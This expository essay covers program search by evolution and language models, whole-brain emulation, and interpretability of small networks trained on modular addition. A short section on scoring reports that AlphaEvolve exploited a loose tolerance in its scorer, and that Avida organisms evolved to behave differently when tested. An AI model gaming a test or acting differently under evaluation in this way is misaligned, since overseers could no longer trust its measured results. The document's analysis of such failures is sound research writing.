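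AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and found a better one on several. But all the problems are ones where a computer can measure how good an answer is.

DiscoRL, by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), has the same goal as AutoML-Zero but uses gradients. It searches for a rule that tells a game-playing program how to learn from its rewards. People had designed such rules by hand for decades. In DiscoRL, many programs learn to play under the current rule, and gradient descent then adjusts the rule so that later programs earn more reward. The resulting rule beat every published one on a standard set of Atari games, and also did better than several leading methods on games not used in the search.

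By 2026, researchers outside Google could run similar searches. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, although its developers did not run AlphaEvolve themselves. *CVEvolve* (2026) applies the approach to processing scientific data. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Eser Aygün and colleagues combine a language model with a tree search to write scientific software. Their system produced 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that did better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

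Some of these searches improve AI itself. AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code for training Gemini, the family of language models it uses, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

### The scoring program has to be cheap and hard to fool

The total testing time in a search is the number of candidates times the time it takes to test each one. AutoML-Zero could test trillions of candidates because each test took a fraction of a millisecond. FunSearch needed millions of suggestions from its language model, while AlphaEvolve, with better models, often needs only thousands, so each test can take hours. If every test took an hour, a million of them in a row would take 114 years and a thousand would take six weeks. Better suggestions therefore let the method use slower tests, but it still needs a way to test candidates.

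The test must also measure the right thing, because the search improves only the score. AutoML-Zero's program with the weights written into it solved the test the researchers had set. In a 2003 profile, *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami recalls running early versions of Avida overnight and finding in the morning that a bug in the code had sent evolution down a strange path.

Charles Ofria, who also worked on Avida, tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. This selected for programs that passed the test, and the population soon consisted of programs that did not copy at all when given the test environment's inputs but copied quickly everywhere else.

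The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the 67 problems, describes the same trouble with AlphaEvolve. One problem asked for a shape in which each corner has four others at exactly the same distance from it. The scoring program accepted distances equal to within a tiny error, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. Tao's remedy is to score with exact arithmetic and assume the worst wherever there is doubt, which takes a lot of human effort.

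That effort can be large. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months on a search of their own, for the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often could not state what they wanted until they saw a program that met their instructions but was useless.

Mathematics and code speed suit this kind of search because candidates can be tested exactly with little compute. No such test exists for holding a conversation or running a company, and a search that produces thousands of candidates will find some that pass any substitute test without doing the task well. Evolution selected directly on survival and reproduction, so no organism could pass without achieving them, but each trial took a lifetime.

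### Code that people can read

Most of these searches produce source code, which programmers can read, test in parts and correct. FunSearch's developers noticed while reading one evolved program that it treated certain groups of properties alike. They built this symmetry into the next search and got a better result on a related problem. Google chose AlphaEvolve's rule for scheduling its data centres over a neural network it had developed for the same task, partly because engineers could read the rule and predict what it would do.

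But readable code can still be hard to follow. In Baum's terms, evolution keeps modules tidy only when tidiness improves fitness. Real and colleagues had to remove many redundant instructions from their evolved algorithms before they could tell what the rest did. A program might use the product of two unrelated quantities as its learning rate merely because that product happened to have a suitable value on the training tasks. To find out which parts mattered, they looked for pieces that had evolved independently in several runs, then deleted them, as biologists knock out a gene, or inserted them into simpler programs.

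A language model tends to write more conventional code, with sensible names and comments, because it learned from code that people wrote for one another. The comments may be wrong about why the program works, so someone still has to check them. DiscoRL's learning rule is a neural network, so it has no such names or comments. Its developers can run it and measure how well it does, but to learn how it works they have to study its weights and activations.

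## Would simulating a whole brain tell us how it thinks?

Evolution has already found at least one program for general intelligence, the human brain. People could try to copy it instead of repeating the search. In a 2008 roadmap for "whole brain emulation", Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed scanning a brain in enough detail to capture every neuron and synapse (a connection between neurons), turning the scan into a model, and running it on a computer.

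Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulating a brain requires no theory of thought. An engineer can move a program to a new kind of computer by imitating the old processor, without knowing what the program does. Similarly, people could emulate a brain if they had the data and knew the rules that individual neurons and synapses follow, even if they did not know how a brain plans a journey or understands a sentence. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, emulation avoids the search through program space. But a successful emulation would not necessarily explain how the brain thinks.

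Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like the author, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it didn't. (In ordinary use, "brain simulation" means any computer model of a lot of neurons, and most of the large ones would not count as emulations.)

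### How fast a computer would have to be

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four ways of estimating the speed required. The most direct one counts signals. On average, each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses carries a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations to handle each signal, the total is

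10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

Another method starts with the computing power needed to roughly imitate the retina and scales it up to the whole brain. A third sets an upper limit by dividing the brain's energy budget by the least energy a computation can use. The last is based on how much information the brain's parts exchange. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

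Computers passed the middle figure long ago. LineShine in Shenzhen was the fastest supercomputer on the November 2026 ranking, at 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). El Capitan in California reached 1.809 × 10^18 and JUPITER in Germany 1.0 × 10^18. LineShine's speed is about 2,200 times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

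But Carlsmith was asking about a program that does the same tasks as a brain, by whatever method. Copying the biology may take far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10^18 operations per second for a model with simple neurons, 10^22 for one that includes each cell's detailed electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that also includes its chemistry. LineShine is fast enough for the first but about 4,500 times too slow for the second, and nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

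### The largest simulations so far

Most very large simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage drains away over time, and each incoming signal raises or lowers it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own signal, called a spike, and the voltage resets to a low value. Suppose the voltage loses a tenth of its value every millisecond, each signal adds 3, and the threshold is 10. Four signals a millisecond apart bring the voltage to 10.3, so the neuron fires. If the same signals arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage never gets above 5, so the neuron doesn't fire.

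In 2013, a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons of this kind, with 10.4 trillion synapses, on the K computer in Kobe, then one of the fastest in the world. That is about 2% of a human brain's neurons and a tenth of its synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, even though the K computer's rated speed was already ten times Carlsmith's 10^15. Simulations like this one spend most of their time fetching connections from memory and passing spikes between processors, so arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast they run.

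| Machine and year | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than a brain by | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 times | Steady firing in a random network |
| Digital Brain on 14,012 graphics processors, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Roughly 100 times | Brain-scan signals at rest and in a visual task |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Up to 32 times | Activity of a mouse cortex at rest |
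| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not stated | Firing at rest, normal and epileptic |

The Digital Brain, also called the Digital Twin Brain, is a simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai with as many neurons as a human brain. Its developers built it from one person's brain scans and adjusted its settings until the simulated blood-flow signals resembled the measured ones. The resemblance is limited evidence that the simulation works like that person's brain, because the developers tuned the model to produce it, and a model can match such coarse signals without having the right activity in its individual neurons.

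The mouse simulation on Fugaku, the successor to the K computer, is far smaller but more detailed. It divides each tree-shaped neuron into many compartments and, according to the Allen Institute, tracks the flow of ions and the voltage in each. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate. He thinks simulations the size of a monkey's brain are now technically possible but would need much more experimental data to be realistic.

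The LineShine run has the most synapses. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the brain into about 20,000 small blocks, using one kind of scan to set the number of neurons in each block and another to estimate how strongly each block connects to the others. The individual synapses are random, and the program doesn't store them. Whenever a neuron fires, a random number generator restarts from the same seed and produces the same list of targets and connection strengths, which cut memory use to about a fifth in a smaller test.

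This is clever engineering, but it also shows how little of a person the model contains. The model has 20,000 blocks, so at most about 400 million numbers describe the connections between them. These numbers, plus some general settings, determine all 100 trillion synapses. Whatever the brain's owner had learned is missing, because the scans can't detect it. The model also can't learn anything new, because Feng and colleagues left learning out for lack of biological evidence. They show the firing of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch, which fire in irregular clusters in the epileptic version and more evenly in the normal one. The computation took about 49 minutes, at about 1% of the machine's peak arithmetic speed.

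*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, by Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), only extrapolates to a network of similar size, with the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the human cortex. Its largest actual run, on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, had 230 million randomly connected neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. Some press reports nonetheless credited JUPITER with the full-size simulation. *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, by Tangermann, for example, describes it as having run there. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes JUPITER's brain project as mapping the human brain at cellular scale, which is anatomy rather than simulation.

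The physicist Markus Diesmann, who leads the simulation work at Jülich, where JUPITER is located, told New Scientist that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. That may be true, and it is a good reason to build them. But none of these models has held a conversation or solved a puzzle. Their synapses are random, so there is no reason to expect them to, just as there is no reason to expect a large language model with random weights to write sensible text. Thomas Nowotny, who models nervous systems at the University of Sussex, told the same magazine that people can make simulations as large as a brain but can't simulate the brain itself.

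### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, would at least replace the random wiring with the real wiring. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few dozen nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes.

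Even a perfect map of the wiring doesn't determine what a network computes. The toy networks for distance and subtraction have the same wiring diagram, so a map without the weights would be the same for both.

Electron microscope images contain some clues to the weights. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, and software can often predict from a synapse's appearance which chemical it releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its target. But as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the images contain very little information about the receptors for that chemical, or about the membrane channels that determine how easily a cell fires. They also don't show the rules by which synapses change with experience. An emulation without those rules might behave normally for a moment, but it couldn't form new memories.

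Researchers could try to work out the missing numbers from recordings of a living brain, but no method yet records individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers also very rarely have both recordings and a wiring map from the same individual. Many different sets of numbers may fit even good recordings, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want experiments that switch neurons on and off and measure what the others do.

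The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and in 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their several thousand connections. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does. In 2023, researchers at Princeton activated its neurons one at a time while recording the others, and found that the wiring map poorly predicted which neurons would respond. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

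Progress has been slow partly because the problem is hard and partly because few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so forty years of research on the worm represents less effort than it sounds. They report that models combining the worm's wiring with a simulated body now reproduce particular behaviours. They recommend fully emulating small animals first, partly to find out which biological details an emulation can leave out.

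### Models built from a fly's wiring

The fruit fly has given more encouraging results. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain with about 139,000 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map into a working model with very few assumptions. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it times a constant, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical that the sending neuron probably uses.

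When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network and reached the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons in between would respond to sugar and which could trigger feeding alone. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of these predictions. So for a quick reflex, the wiring determines much of the behaviour, even in a model that treats every neuron in the same crude way. The test provides less evidence about behaviour that depends on hunger, memory or the fly's recent past.

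Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used gradient descent to estimate the properties of neurons and synapses that the map leaves out. They built networks with the wiring of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system and treated the missing properties as unknown weights. They trained the networks to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies. The trained networks' activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to edges moving in a given direction.

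This works because the researchers knew the circuit's purpose. They used that purpose, which belongs to Marr's top level (what the system computes and why), to define the loss, and the wiring ruled out most other solutions. A whole brain would be much harder, since nobody can write down a loss for everything a fly does, let alone a person.

Early in 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and called it an embodied whole-brain emulation. The company had connected Shiu's model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Critics objected that the brain model only gave a few general commands, such as to walk forward or turn, and that ready-made control software moved the legs. In a real fly, the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, controls the legs, but the brain map doesn't include it. By Zanichelli and colleagues'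 definition, the walking was at best a simulation, because the leg movements didn't have the same causes as a real fly's. The brain model's role in turning simulated sensory input into commands is more interesting, but a convincing demonstration would have to show that scrambling the model's wiring ruins the behaviour.

Mammals are much further off. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before preserving the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Structure and activity rarely come from the same animal, and having both showed that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. But a cubic millimetre is about one part in 500 of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping at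 roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the original worm map. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

Suppose someone had enough money and data to make a perfect working copy of a brain. A University of Electro-Communications press release (2025) about the Fugaku simulation describes a new frontier where "understanding the brain means, quite literally, being able to build one". In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a similar idea on a microprocessor, which people had already built and understood.

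Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor behind the Apple I and the Atari 2600 games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its wiring, including 3,510 transistors, or electrically controlled switches. A simulation based on this wiring runs the original software. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, and they already knew the correct explanation of how the chip works. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. These parts are built from simple logic gates, which are made of transistors.

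They then analysed the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience.

They began with the wiring diagram, using an algorithm designed for connectomes to sort the transistors into types by their connections. But the transistors are all basically the same kind of switch, and grouping them this way didn't reveal what any part of the chip was for.

Jonas and Kording next imitated lesion studies, in which neuroscientists learn about brain areas from what people and animals can no longer do after damage to them. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. The transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed do simple things such as adding two bits, which that game happened to require when it started and the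 others didn't. A careless researcher might wrongly conclude from the lesions that these transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

They also looked for transistors whose activity tracks something in the outside world, the way some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at a certain angle. Several transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. But no transistor in the chip is dedicated to brightness. The chip computes the picture through a long series of general operations, and some transistors happen to switch more often when the result is bright.

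Looking at many transistors together didn't help much either. Pairs were only weakly correlated while larger groups had strong common patterns, as in the retina. The average activity of a region had rhythms much like brain waves, though the chip doesn't use them for anything. A statistical test for which regions influence which others picked out some plausible connections between known parts of the chip, but didn't show what information passed between them or what the parts did with it. Reducing all the activity to a few common patterns produced one that followed the chip's clock and another that followed the signal for reading and writing memory. These are real features of the design, but someone who didn't already know about them would have had trouble recognising them.

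The methods found plenty of structure, and some of it was real. But none of them found the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, or how transistors form gates and gates form an adder. The researchers had a perfect simulation and complete data, so a lack of either can't explain the failure.

One can object that a brain isn't much like a chip. A processor uses the same few registers for everything, whereas brain areas specialise to some extent, so we can probably learn more from lesions in a brain. Brains also cope with the loss of single neurons, while almost half of the chip's transistors are individually essential. A good experimenter would also have gone beyond three complicated games and compared what the chip did when running tiny programs that differ in one instruction, much as psychologists design tasks that differ in one respect. Jonas and Kording accept that the chip differs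 from a brain in many ways, but they think methods meant to explain complex information processing should do better on a simple, fully recorded example.

Engineers can understand the same chip from its wiring diagram because they know from experience what gates and registers look like and what a processor is supposed to do. This suggests that collecting more data won't be enough unless neuroscientists also have better ideas about what brains compute. We can conclude only so much about brains from the chip, though, because nobody designed brains around parts that people have names for, and a brain may have no short description.

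### Twenty million lobster circuits

Even if researchers measured every synapse and every cell in a circuit, there is good reason not to treat those numbers as the explanation of how the circuit works. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) shows that circuits with very different parameters can produce similar activity.

They modelled a circuit in the stomach of lobsters and crabs, where groups of neurons fire in a fixed order, over and over, to drive the muscles that filter food. Their model has three cells. They had already found several different versions of each cell that behave realistically, and used five of the first, five of the second and six of the third, which makes 150 combinations. The cells are linked by seven synapses, four of which could take any of five strengths and three any of six. This gives 5^4 × 6^3, or 135,000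 combinations, so the number of circuits is

150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

They simulated all of them. About a fifth produced the right general rhythm. Of all the circuits simulated, 452,516, or about one in 45, also had features such as the speed of the rhythm and the length of each cell's bursts within the range found in real lobsters. On the scale used for the foragers and the ants, that is 5.5 bits, which makes such a circuit slightly easier to find at random than a good forager.

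The successful circuits differed substantially. A synapse could be very strong in one circuit and almost absent in another with a nearly identical rhythm, because differences elsewhere made up for it. As in a trained neural network, the numbers someone measures are one of many sets that would produce the same behavior.

These were models, and an animal may not use all the options a model has. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether such a database can support conclusions about how real circuits are built. The objection is reasonable, but later measurements partly answer it. In 2006, David Schulz and colleagues found that the same identified cell can have two to four times as many of some channels in one crab as in another. So real circuits vary a good deal, though perhaps not as much as the models allow.

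An emulation built by averaging data from several animals can fail even if every measurement is correct. Suppose a circuit works when the product of two strengths is 16. One animal has strengths of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. The averages are 5 and 5, and their product is 25, so the averaged circuit fails. Modellers have run into this problem with real neurons, and it is one reason to want all the data from one individual.

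The variety also changes what counts as a good explanation. Someone who knew every number in one lobster's circuit could predict its rhythm but wouldn't know which numbers mattered. To find out, they would have to compare many working circuits or disturb one and see what breaks. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports doing both with 100 different versions of a similar circuit, generated to have similar outputs. When the properties of the cells and synapses in each were changed, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells. This finding explains a little about how such circuits work, because it also applies to circuits nobody has measured.

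### What people could do with a copy

A simulated brain would also allow experiments that are impossible on a living one. The lobster studies specified the synapses in 20 million simulated circuits, which no laboratory could do with live lobsters. With a simulated brain, researchers could record every neuron at once, save the brain's state, change a single synapse and run it again from the same moment. Feng and colleagues hope to use their model this way to study epilepsy and other disorders, and to predict the effects of drugs.

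These experiments would help a lot, but people would still have to choose which ones to do. Silencing each of the 9 million neurons in the simulated mouse cortex in turn, and simulating one second of activity each time, could take all of Fugaku about nine years. A human brain has about 4 × 10^21 pairs of neurons, so silencing every pair is not feasible. A list of the results would also explain little, like the list of *Donkey Kong* transistors, unless someone had an idea of what the neurons were doing.

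In the 1990s, theorists suggested that an animal could keep track of which way it is facing with a ring of neurons. Neighbours on the ring excite each other and more distant neurons inhibit each other, so there is only one patch of activity, which moves round the ring as the animal turns. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a patch moving round a ring-shaped structure in a fly's brain, and the fly's connectome later revealed wiring much like what the theory needed. The explanation is short, and it applies to any ring with this pattern of connections, whatever their exact strengths. But people found it by thinking about how an animal could keep track of its heading, and then used the recordings and the connectome to check it.

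An emulated brain would probably speed up this kind of work, since researchers could test an idea in an afternoon instead of over several years. Researchers who study trained neural networks can already run such experiments whenever they like, and an emulation would put neuroscientists in roughly the same position.

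## Has any trained network been understood completely?

The trained network that people understand best does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. Hours on a clock add the same way with 12 in place of 113, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In 2023 researchers announced that they had fully worked out how such a network does this. They had explained most of it, but others have since pointed out a gap in the explanation and found similar networks that use a different method.

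### A network that learns late

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of this kind, using 97 instead of 113. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It trains on part of the table and must fill in the rest. In one run on division, a network trained on half the table got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. Power and colleagues named this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

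Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a network that had gone through such a jump. It was a small transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer first turns each symbol into a list of numbers called an embedding, which here has 128 entries. Attention heads then mix information from the different symbols, in proportions that depend on the symbols. This network has four heads, followed by a layer of 512 neurons and a final step that scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest score. It has about 227,000 weights and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

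### Adding by turning

If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn subtracts p. The network uses several such circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, so consecutive numbers are k places apart. The embedding stores each number's position on each circle as the cosine and sine of its angle.

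Writing w for 2πk/p, the network combines the two positions with the addition formulas taught in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up these scores over its circles, giving some circles more weight than others.

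For example, take 5 + 4 with p = 7. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. On circle 1, each number is about 51.4 degrees on from the last. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The formulas give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of 2. The scores on all three circles are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
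|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Circle 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Circle 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Circle 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the answers 1 and 3 come fairly close. Adding the other circles makes the gap large. With 113 numbers, the margins on a single circle are much smaller. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on circle 14, but −0.990 on circle 35. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five circles: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

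### How the circles grow

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles mattered, they could go back through the training and watch them form. At each stage they measured how well the network did on its training examples without those circles, and how well it did using only them.

In the first 1,400 steps the network memorised its examples, and the circles played no part. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, removing the circles did more and more damage, although the network still did badly on new pairs. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100%. So the network had built most of the circular method before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to leftover memorised answers, which act as noise and spoil the new method's results.

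These networks needed some pressure towards small weights, which favours the circular method over the memorised table. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### The evidence, and a gap in the middle

The first evidence is in the weights. A list of 113 numbers can be written as a mixture of 56 waves, one for each distinct circle. Random weights would use all 56 about equally, but the embedding uses only six, and the later parts of the network use only five of those. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores match cosines and sines on these five circles with an error of about half a percent.

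The formula also agrees with what the network computes. The network gives a score to every possible answer for every pair, about 1.4 million in all, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in these scores.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by ablation, removing or overwriting parts of the network. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only the five circles cut it by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions through which the neurons pass on the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for random guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, used the same method with three or four circles each, mostly different ones.

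Together, these results are strong evidence for the explanation. But if the network does better when everything the explanation leaves out is removed, the explanation describes a cleaner program than the one in the weights. The explanation also fits some neurons better than others. A simple formula using one circle accounts for more than 85% of the variation in only 433 of the 512 neurons.

The explanation has a bigger gap in the middle of the network. The addition formulas require multiplying cosines and sines, but a neuron can only add up its inputs and replace negative results with zero. Two of the attention heads do some of the multiplying, for one circle each, so the neurons have to do the rest. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Nanda and colleagues showed that this layer outputs the right products but not how it computes them. It proposes that the neurons perform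 numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many thin slices.

Despite this, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. It also explains networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number, which had looked much messier because they seemed to use every wave at once, but only because researchers were looking for the wrong waves. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Since 6 is 3^3 and 4 is 3^4, their product is 3^7, which leaves a remainder of 3, as does 24. If we relabel the numbers by their exponents, the network turns out to use a few circles again. Someone who didn't know this mathematics could easily have concluded that the network had no readable method.

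### The clock and the pizza

Finding that a network arranges numbers on circles is not enough to show how it adds them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found two methods, which they call the clock and the pizza. The clock is the method that Nanda's group found.

The pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 is towards 8 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza the midpoint falls in.

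The midpoint's direction gives an angle t that is half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. One way is to use |cos t| − |sin t|, which is roughly cos 2t, though at 22.5 degrees the first is 0.54 and the second is 0.71. This suits neurons because it needs absolute values rather than products, and two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, as in the toy network for distance. The trained networks use a more complicated version.

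If the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about the sum. This gives the two methods different scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

With p = 7, the clock gives the right answer the same score for 5 + 4 as for 6 + 3. On circle 1, the pizza multiplies that score by 0.90 for 5 + 4 but by only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on it. Zhong and colleagues checked for this pattern in a network whose attention heads always gave both numbers the same weight. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. One circle gave the right answer for only 33% of pairs, while three gave 91%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

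Changing how strongly the attention heads responded to the input could move networks from one method to the other. Strong attention favoured the clock method, because attention can do the multiplication that method requires. Wider networks switched to the clock only at higher attention strengths. Some networks may have used both methods at once, on different circles.

Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for arranging numbers on circles. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. So even for simple addition, we may understand one trained network and still not know how the next one works.

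*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single description for all of these networks, in which the clock and the pizza are both approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5, although neither remainder is enough alone. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer down to a rough set of candidates, and together the circles leave only one.

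I think this fairly describes what the two methods have in common, but they differ in how they combine the two numbers and in which pairs are hard for them. Whether they count as one method or two depends on how much detail an explanation should include.

### Using an explanation to prove something

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test. We can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, but if we understand how it works, we should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this tests an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, since a wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee and a long one gives a long proof.

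One study examined 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have attention but no layer of neurons, and they are right 99.92% of the time on average. The attention a number gets is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, so 12 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as 10. The network then copies the number with the most attention to its output.

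The first proof runs a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 2^47 operations. A second proof relies on the simple way the network's parts combine. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. This proof takes about 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. A third proof also uses the explanation of how attention depends on size. It takes about 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70.2%, and some other short proofs guarantee almost nothing.

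The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten unexplained effects can each raise or lower a score by 1. If they are independent, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be about 3. But without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for 10. In a real network such errors multiply from one step to the next, and the worst case soon becomes far larger than anything that actually happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, and suggest that estimates of the typical case might work better than proofs.

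Still, better explanations do score higher on this test. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the weights do the copying.

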